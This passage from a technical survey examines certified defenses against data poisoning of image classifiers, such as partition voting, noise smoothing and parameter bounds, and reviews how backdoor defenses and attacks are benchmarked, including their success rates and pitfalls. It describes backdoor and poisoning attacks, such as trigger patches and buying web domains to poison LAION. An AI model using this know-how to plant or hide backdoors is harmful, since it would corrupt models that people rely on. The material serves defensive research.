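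Even a unanimous vote certifies at most k/2 changes, so a larger certificate needs more parts, which leaves each network less data. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from Levine and Feizi and certified shares from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022). An image counts as certified correct if the vote is right and the certificate covers the given number of changes.

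| Parts | Images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Certified correct, 10 changes | Certified correct, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – | – |

The airplane is an unusually favorable case. With 250 parts, only 19.0% of test images were certified correct against 40 changes, and 13.6% against 50. The vote's accuracy is also far below the 99.5% of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, though part of the gap comes from the older, simpler network design used in these tests.

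The method does much better on handwritten digits, which a network can learn from very few examples. With 3,000 parts of 20 images each, the vote was right 93.4% of the time, and half of the test images were certified correct against 509 changes.

### What splitting costs on a larger dataset

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested the same defense on ImageNet, with its 1.28 million training images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network chose the right label out of 1,000 for 52.5% of test images. Splitting the data into three parts lowered this to 35.9%, and using 16 parts lowered it to 18.3%. With 16 parts, no certificate can cover more than eight changes.

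Accuracy fell less when the correct label only had to be among the top 100 guesses, from 97.0% for a single network to 83.2% for the 16-way vote. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one, because the researchers made each network narrower as the number of parts grew. The narrower networks may account for some of the lost accuracy.

In practice, the vote can withstand more poison than its certificate guarantees. Wang and Feizi added a black patch to 32 training images and gave them false labels. This backdoor succeeded 70.3% of the time against the single network and 22.5% against the 16-way vote. With 128 poisoned images, the vote helped much less, reducing the success rate only from 95.0% to 83.5%. A one-pixel trigger needed far more poison, even against the single network. With 1,281 poisoned images, it worked 67.4% of the time against the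 single network and 0.35% against the vote.

These results fit the evidence that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share. Splitting the data into k parts leaves the share in each part about the same but divides the number by k, so a network that would learn the backdoor from 1,281 examples may not learn it from 80.

The certificate also applies to test images with a trigger, but it only guarantees that the poison didn't change the answer. If the trigger would fool a network trained on clean data, the vote can still be wrong.

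### A web-scale budget

An attacker could once control about 40,000 images in LAION-400M for $60 a year. To certify an answer against that many inserted images, a defender needs a gap of 80,000 votes. Even if the vote is unanimous, that takes at least 80,000 networks, each trained on at most 5,000 of the 400 million images. If the gap is 36% of the votes, as in the airplane example, the defender needs about 222,000 networks, each trained on about 1,800 images.

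An attacker who buys domains replaces images instead of adding them. Each replacement counts as two changes, so the minimum rises to 160,000 networks, each trained on 2,500 images. If the defender assigned images to parts by web address, a replaced image would stay in the same part and count as one change. Assigning them by domain might help much more, because all the images on a bought domain would fall into one part. The certificate would then count domains instead of images, much as the monthly classifiers described earlier count months. However, a few huge hosting sites could make the parts very uneven, and Levine and Feizi didn't test either variant.

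Splitting the training set does the most harm to rare but useful features. If only 500 of the 400 million pictures show a certain road sign, at most 500 of the 80,000 networks train on one, and the rest outvote them. A better voting scheme can't fix this, because a certificate that covers r deletions guarantees the same answer after any r images are removed. If r is at least 500, deleting every picture of the sign would leave all the certified answers unchanged. What a model learns from so few images therefore can't determine an answer with such a certificate, whether the images are poison or the only pictures of something real.

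### Reusing each image

Finite Aggregation (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets somewhat larger certificates from the same amount of data per network. It splits the training set into k·d small parts and gives each part to d of k·d networks, so each network still trains on about 1/k of the data and each image still reaches 1/k of the networks.

The gain comes from looking at how those d networks already vote. With k = 250 and d = 16, there are 4,000 networks, and an inserted image can reach 16 of them. Suppose ten of those 16 vote for the winner, four for the runner-up and two for other classes. Moving all 16 votes to the runner-up narrows the gap by 10 × 2 + 2 × 1, or 22 votes. The simpler calculation, which treats all 16 as votes for the winner, gives 32. To certify r changes, the defender adds up the r largest such losses and checks that the total can't close the gap.

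On CIFAR-10, with k = 250 and d = 16, the share of images certified correct against 20 changes rose from 34.0% to 37.6%. The largest improvement at any setting was 3.9 percentage points, which came from using 1,600 networks instead of 50 at k = 50.

Better use of unlabeled data may help more, at least outside vision. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that splitting a citation network into 100 parts cut accuracy to just over 20%. In its experiments, co-training and self-training, which both learn from unlabeled examples, generally brought accuracy back to 70–80%.

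### When only the labels can change

Certificates can be much larger if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then trust the images, so every classifier can use all of them without their labels. Levine and Feizi trained one feature extractor on all the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, then trained 1,000 small classifiers on 50 labels each. By majority vote, the classifiers reached 89.0% accuracy, twice that of the 1,000-part defense against arbitrary changes, and half of the test images were certified to stay correctly classified despite 392 changed labels.

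*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that takes a vote over noisy labels, much as randomized smoothing does over noisy images. In effect, the method flips each training label at random with a fixed probability, trains on many such versions, and returns the most common answer. For linear classifiers, it calculates the result directly, without the repeated training. Levine and Feizi report that the method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 changed labels.

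Voting certificates assume that one changed label is enough to change a network's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each network can withstand, then find the fewest that could change the result of the vote. Suppose ten networks vote eight to two, the winning class also wins ties, and changing any one vote takes at least 40 changed labels. An attacker has to change four votes to change the result, so the ordinary certificate covers three changed labels. Changing four votes takes at least 160 changed labels, so the new certificate covers 159.

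On CIFAR-10, their certificate covered a median of 219 changed labels with ten parts, but only 173 with 1,000 parts. The 2020 figure of 392 isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a different model and applies to half of all test images, while the newer medians cover only correctly classified ones. A single model trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the dataset. These results cast doubt on whether strong certificates need very many parts.

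However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and for real networks it is an approximation that improves with width. The tested networks also used features from a pre-trained extractor, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a deep network trained from scratch.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the attacker's answer on a chosen test image. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so they calculate bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data, solve each part exactly and add the results. This works because a classifier that fits the whole changed dataset also fits each part of it.

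In one example, changing two labels out of thousands was enough for a linear classifier that fit the data to misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The victim's training algorithm might choose a different classifier that gets the digit right, but a certificate that holds for every linear classifier fitting the data could cover only one changed label for that image.

### Adding noise to the training set

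Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, extend randomized smoothing from single images to whole training sets. They make many copies of the training set, add fresh Gaussian noise to every image in each copy, train a network on each, and take a vote. If an attacker adds patterns δ₁, …, δᵣ to r training images, the poison can't change the smoothed answer as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

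The right-hand side is the certified radius for perturbed inputs, except that pA and pB are now shares of the networks' votes. When all r patterns are the same, the limit on each pattern's L2 length is proportional to 1/√r. With σ = 0.2, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the limit is about 0.26 if the attacker poisons one training image and about 0.011 if the attacker poisons 500. The white square described earlier has a length of 4.2, so even one copy of it is far outside the guarantee.

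Weber and colleagues tested triggers with a length of only 0.1. They fine-tuned 1,000 networks on 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images, and certified correct predictions for about 24% of the triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the figure was between 9% and 16%, depending on the trigger.

This guarantee does not cover false labels, because it compares the poisoned training set with one that has no trigger but still has the attacker's labels. For a dirty-label backdoor, it therefore shows only that the trigger made no difference, and the false labels may still have done harm.

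### Bounding the parameters

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) certify a single ordinary training run. For each parameter, their algorithm keeps an interval containing every value the parameter could have reached under the allowed poisoning. At each step, it bounds the possible gradients, allowing for poison in the current and all earlier batches, and widens the interval accordingly.

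Suppose a parameter is exactly 0.50, the step size is 0.1, and poisoning could put the gradient anywhere between −0.2 and 0.3. After the step, the parameter lies between 0.47 and 0.52. When training ends, the defender looks for the worst-behaving network whose parameters all lie within their intervals. If even that network gives the right answer, no allowed attack could have caused a wrong one.

This approach covers availability attacks, targeted poisoning and backdoors, and it doesn't require the defender to split the data. But if the attacker can insert arbitrary images, the training algorithm has to clip each example's gradient, because otherwise one image could move the parameters without limit.

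The intervals can grow much wider than any real attack would make them, because the algorithm picks the most harmful n examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set of n for all of them. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who propose a rival method, write that the bounds become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and that earlier tests used only small networks.

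### How much poison any learner can tolerate

Better methods may still face a general limit. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an image accurately, then no defense can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of clean data and can both insert and remove examples.

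The intuition is that if one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples will contain about one poisoned example. The researchers proved the conjecture for three simplified problems:

- The learner already knows which images belong together and only has to match each group to its label.
- The images have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorize each label.
- Each class follows a bell curve of the same shape around its own center.

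Nobody has proved the conjecture for natural photographs. If it holds for them, a learner can tolerate 40,000 poisoned images among 400 million only on tasks it can learn from roughly 10,000 examples. For an object that appears in one picture in a million, a learner needs about a million random pictures to see it once. The limit is then about 400 poisoned images, roughly the number of pictures of the object in the dataset.

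The conjecture also implies that Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defense if its networks learn as efficiently as possible. Wang, Levine and Feizi therefore improved the networks instead of the vote. With stronger augmentation, the networks reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half the data. This roughly doubled the number of changes the vote could withstand at similar accuracy, and on German traffic signs augmentation more than tripled that number.

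The limit applies to one test image at a time, as do most certified accuracies, and the most effective poison may differ from image to image. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture therefore overestimates the power of availability attacks, which have to harm many predictions with the same poison. The difference was small for a single change on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts. The vote was certified correct on 67.9% of images taken separately, while its accuracy over the whole test set was guaranteed to be at least 68.8%.

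### Outside the bound or the stated access

A certificate guarantees nothing if the dataset contains more poison than the certificate covers, and the defender usually doesn't know how much poison there is. Suppose an attacker has poisoned enough images that 200 of 250 networks give the attacker's label to a picture with a trigger, while the other 50 give the correct label. The gap is 150 votes, so the formula certifies the attacker's label against about 75 changes. This certificate is correct, but it means that removing 75 of the poisoned images wouldn't correct the answer.

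A certificate also holds only against the kinds of tampering it assumes. Levine and Feizi's guarantee for changed labels fails if the attacker can alter even one image, because all 1,000 classifiers share a feature extractor trained on every image. None of the voting certificates covers an attacker who controls the training code or edits the trained networks. They also don't cover a sticker designed to fool the trained networks, because each certificate applies to one exact test image and adding the sticker changes that image.

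## How defenses are tested, and what the tests miss

Apart from certificates, nearly all the evidence for defenses against poisoning is experimental. The results depend on the dataset, attack, network and settings that researchers choose, and most papers try only a narrow range of each.

### What 183 papers tested

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. More than 73% of the defenses had tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% had tests on ImageNet-1K. (Their conclusion says that 73% used *only* the two small datasets, but most papers used three datasets, so the weaker statement seems more likely.)

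BadNets and blended overlays were the most common attacks, and the reviewers dated all of the top five to 2021 or earlier. Only nine papers reported how stealthy their attacks were, and about 5% reported how long the defense took to run.

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, with a larger share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). This count includes weak adaptive attacks as well as strong ones, but it is a better guide than the statement in their introduction that defenses almost never face an adaptive attacker.

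### Rerunning the defenses

Abad and colleagues then tested about fifteen published defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network designs. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, *Narcissus* (a clean-label attack) and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal perturbation. Poison rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some runs used unpoisoned data. In all, 2,798 runs finished, after more than 170 days of computing.

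The table shows results for six of the defenses at a poison rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and networks. The first row averages the undefended results in the paper's appendix, which combine all poison rates, so it is only a rough baseline. For ImageNet-1K, this row covers BadNets, Blended and WaNet, the three attacks that worked on that dataset.

| Defense | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
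|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all poison rates) | 74% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB (plants a harmless backdoor of its own) | 36.7% | 64.8% | did not finish | did not finish |
| I-BAU (unlearns the trigger) | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Trap and Replace (confines the backdoor to a replaceable part) | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
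| Metasift (looks for a clean subset of the data) | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |

On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB offer the best compromise between removing the backdoor and preserving the model's performance, but the backdoor still works a third of the time, which is a serious problem. On ImageNet-1K, every defense except Metasift either leaves the backdoor working or ruins the model.

Metasift works well on ImageNet-1K but poorly on CIFAR-100, so testing it on only one of them would be misleading. On ImageNet-1K, its accuracy is between 66% and 80% depending on the network, about the same as without a defense, and attack success stays below 2% at every poison rate. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is about 12% at most poison rates, and attacks still succeed 68% of the time at a poison rate of 20%. Abad and colleagues don't explain the difference.

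NAD's 50% attack success on ImageNet-1K does not measure the backdoor, because the figure was also 50% when the data was not poisoned. Clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what random guessing gives with 1,000 classes. Each network probably gives the same answer for every image, so its attack success is 100% if that answer is the attacker's label and 0% otherwise. Attack success therefore means little unless clean accuracy is also reported.

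### Why Spectral Signatures gets worse

Average attack success on CIFAR-100 after Spectral Signatures rises from 41% at a poison rate of 0.5% to 95% at 20%. Part of the rise may occur because more poison usually makes a backdoor stronger. The undefended results aren't split by poison rate, so this effect can't be subtracted. The mix of attacks also changes, because the clean-label ceiling on CIFAR-100 rules out *Narcissus* at the higher rates.

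A simple calculation suggests another cause. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and ImageNet-1K has about 1,280. If all the poisoned images get the same false label, they soon outnumber the clean images in that class:

| Dataset and poison rate | Poisoned images | Their share of the target class | Attack success after Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 0.5% | 250 | 33% | 41.4% |
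| CIFAR-100, 1% | 500 | 50% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 2,500 | 83% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 10,000 | 95% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet-1K, 0.5% | 6,400 | 83% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet-1K, 1% | 12,800 | 91% | 84.6% |
| ImageNet-1K, 5% | 64,000 | 98% | 97.7% |

Spectral Signatures measures how far each image lies from the class average. Once most of the class is poison, that average lies closer to the poison, and the filter removes the clean images first. Few attackers could fill 95% of a class with poison, and a defender would notice just by counting the images in each class. The results at high poison rates are therefore a poor guide to how the filter would do against a realistic attacker. The 41% result at the lowest rate is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

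### Whether default settings are to blame

Abad and colleagues ran every defense with its default settings, and they concede that this probably understated how well several of them work. Developers often choose a defense's defaults on CIFAR-10, so a poor result on ImageNet-1K may only mean that a setting needs adjusting.

I think this objection is strong for the ruined models but much weaker for the surviving backdoors. A defender with a clean test set would see an accuracy of 0.1% immediately and try other settings. But they would need the trigger to see that a backdoor had survived, and they don't have it. Default settings may therefore be a fair test of whether a defense removes the backdoor, though not of how much it reduces accuracy.

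Tuning can also make a defense look better than it is. ANP masks suspicious neurons, and the BackdoorBench test platform sets ANP's threshold by measuring attack success on the test images. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) replaced this with a rule that a real defender could follow. With that rule, ANP lowered the accuracy of an essentially unpoisoned network by 6.44 percentage points, up from 2.49.

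### Attacks that work only in their own tests

Attacks depend on the test setup at least as much as defenses do. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, recreated four attacks on CIFAR-10 in close to their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials per setting and chose the targets at random. These are the success rates:

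| Attack | Original conditions | Standard training | ResNet-18 as victim | Changes limited to 8/255 | Victim's network unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 80% | 16% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 10% | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 59% | 2% |

"Standard training" here means ordinary gradient descent with normalized data and random crops and flips, which most engineers already use. The main text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope, a relative of Bullseye Polytope. The original conditions for convex polytope already used ResNet-18, and those for the label-consistent attack already used a network the attacker didn't have, so the unchanged figures for these two attacks are not evidence of robustness.

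The two attacks without a trigger also depended on the exact target photograph. When the researchers flipped it left to right, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope fell from 88% to 40%.

The researchers then tested six attacks on a common benchmark that limited each pixel change to 8/255. When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time on average across three networks. None of the other five reached 3%. When the victim instead retrained only the final layer of a public network, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker had that network and 8.5% if not. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rates were 100% and 10.5%.

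A defense that cuts feature collision's success rate to zero in from-scratch training accomplishes almost nothing, since the attack succeeds only about 1% of the time without it. The problem persisted after 2021. In Abad and colleagues' tests without defenses, AdvDoor succeeded at least 95% of the time on CIFAR-100, but at most 6% on MNIST and at most 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. *Narcissus* never passed 2% on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, though on ImageNet-1K the clean-label ceiling kept its poison rate below that of the other attacks.

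Some published tests use attacks so weak that nearly any defense looks strong. Others use unrealistic attacks, which can make a useful defense look worthless.

### Faults that reviewers found earlier

*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) describes three common faults in tests of these defenses. Researchers tried too few of the settings an attacker might use in training, made narrow assumptions about the trigger, and skipped adaptive attacks. Veldanda and Garg then ran several well-known defenses against nine backdoors, and no defense stopped all nine.

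Three defenses failed against backdoors that broke their assumptions. Fine-Pruning stopped a sunglasses backdoor in its original paper, but when Veldanda and Garg trained a similar backdoor with different settings, the backdoor still worked 96% of the time after pruning. STRIP, set to reject 3% of clean images, missed 99% of images with the trigger when the attacker's target label depended on the image's true class. Neural Cleanse reduced attack success to below 20% for three of the nine backdoors tested, and for two of those three the testers had to tell it the target class.

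Two years later, Cinà and colleagues listed the attacks that each defense had been tested against. Researchers had tested around fifty defenses against patch triggers, but only eleven against triggers made of natural objects or attributes. They had tested roughly one defense in six against more than one kind of trigger. The few adaptive backdoor attacks that Cinà and colleagues found tended to break the same handful of defenses, so nobody knew much about how well the rest would withstand such attacks.

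Adaptive attacks seem to have become more common since then, judging by the 58% in the 2025 count, though the reviews measured this differently. Datasets and poison rates have changed less. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs for their main tests and put ImageNet-1K in an appendix. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) presents a defense tested on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with 10% of the data poisoned. In its clean-label attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the attacker poisons every image in the target class. Poisoning this much data can favor some defenses, such as Anti-Backdoor Learning.

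CIFAR-10 remains a common benchmark partly because attackers test on datasets that existing defenses can run on, and defenders then use the same datasets to compare their results against published attacks. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces a clean-label attack, uses CIFAR-10 as its main benchmark because most existing defenses support it. One of the defenses it tests, PoisonSpot, needed too many resources to run on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

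A hidden test set removes one source of bias. In the US program behind the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, developers submitted their detection software, and NIST ran it on models the developers had never seen. The evaluators built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. False alarms were still a major problem, because detectors often flagged ordinary classification errors as backdoors. The evaluators had to train the models to high accuracy to limit these false alarms.

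Hidden tests can still go out of date. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's design, warns that public collections, including TrojAI's, change little after release. A defense tuned to one round of triggers may then look robust but fail against the next kind of attack. TrojAI also used trained models, so it provides no comparable test for filters that work on training data.

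### What a sound test has to state

Researchers testing a defense have to state what the attacker and the defender each control. In Veldanda and Garg's test, the attacker chose the training settings, so Fine-Pruning's failure doesn't show that it would fail against someone who only contributes images. Defenses also differ in how much clean data they receive. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, NAD received clean images equal to 5% of the data and PDB received 10%, while Spectral Signatures needs none by design. Abad and colleagues followed no single threat model, so NAD and PDB may lead on CIFAR-100 partly because of the clean images they receive.

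The percentage of training data that is poisoned is not enough to describe an attacker's budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the label-consistent backdoor rose from 6% to 92%, reversing their ranking. Researchers should also report the number of poisoned images and their share of the target class. It helps to consider where those images would come from. The same study searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Even an attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a 1,000-class dataset would control only 0.01% of the whole.

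An adaptive attack has to target the assumption the defense relies on, as Qi and colleagues' attacks did with separation in latent space. It also has to work when the defense is switched off, because otherwise its failure against the defense isn't evidence that the defense works.

**An undefended baseline** should use the same network, dataset and poison rate as the defended runs. In Abad and colleagues' baselines, an undefended ResNet-18 scored 57.7% on ImageNet-1K with no poison and about 64% to 65% with it. Poison is very unlikely to improve a network's score by six points or more, so something else must have differed between the runs.

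**Accuracy loss on clean data.** Most defenders will run a defense on unpoisoned data, yet most papers in the 2025 review don't discuss what happens in that case. Xu and colleagues measured the effect by training a "twin" of each poisoned network in the same way, but with at most ten poisoned images. In BackdoorBench's BadNets tests, seven of eight defenses lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, Anti-Backdoor Learning, lowered it by 33 points.

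They also found that a configuration error distorts some published measurements of how defenses affect accuracy. For WaNet and two other attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction in step size for the moment training ends, so it never takes effect. This leaves the networks undertrained, and a defense that trains them further can seem to improve them. On WaNet's twins, three such defenses raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the schedule, the same defenses lowered it by 0.78 points. Of the 48 defense papers they read in full, two relied on these undertrained networks to claim that a defense did not reduce accuracy.

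**Variation between runs.** When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single run could make such a defense look either good or useless. For an attack that succeeds in a share p of N independent trials, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

When an attack's success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 5 percentage points with 100 trials and about 16 with ten. The original CIFAR-10 tests of the hidden-trigger backdoor used ten randomly chosen pairs of classes, too few to tell an attack that works half the time from one that works two thirds of the time.
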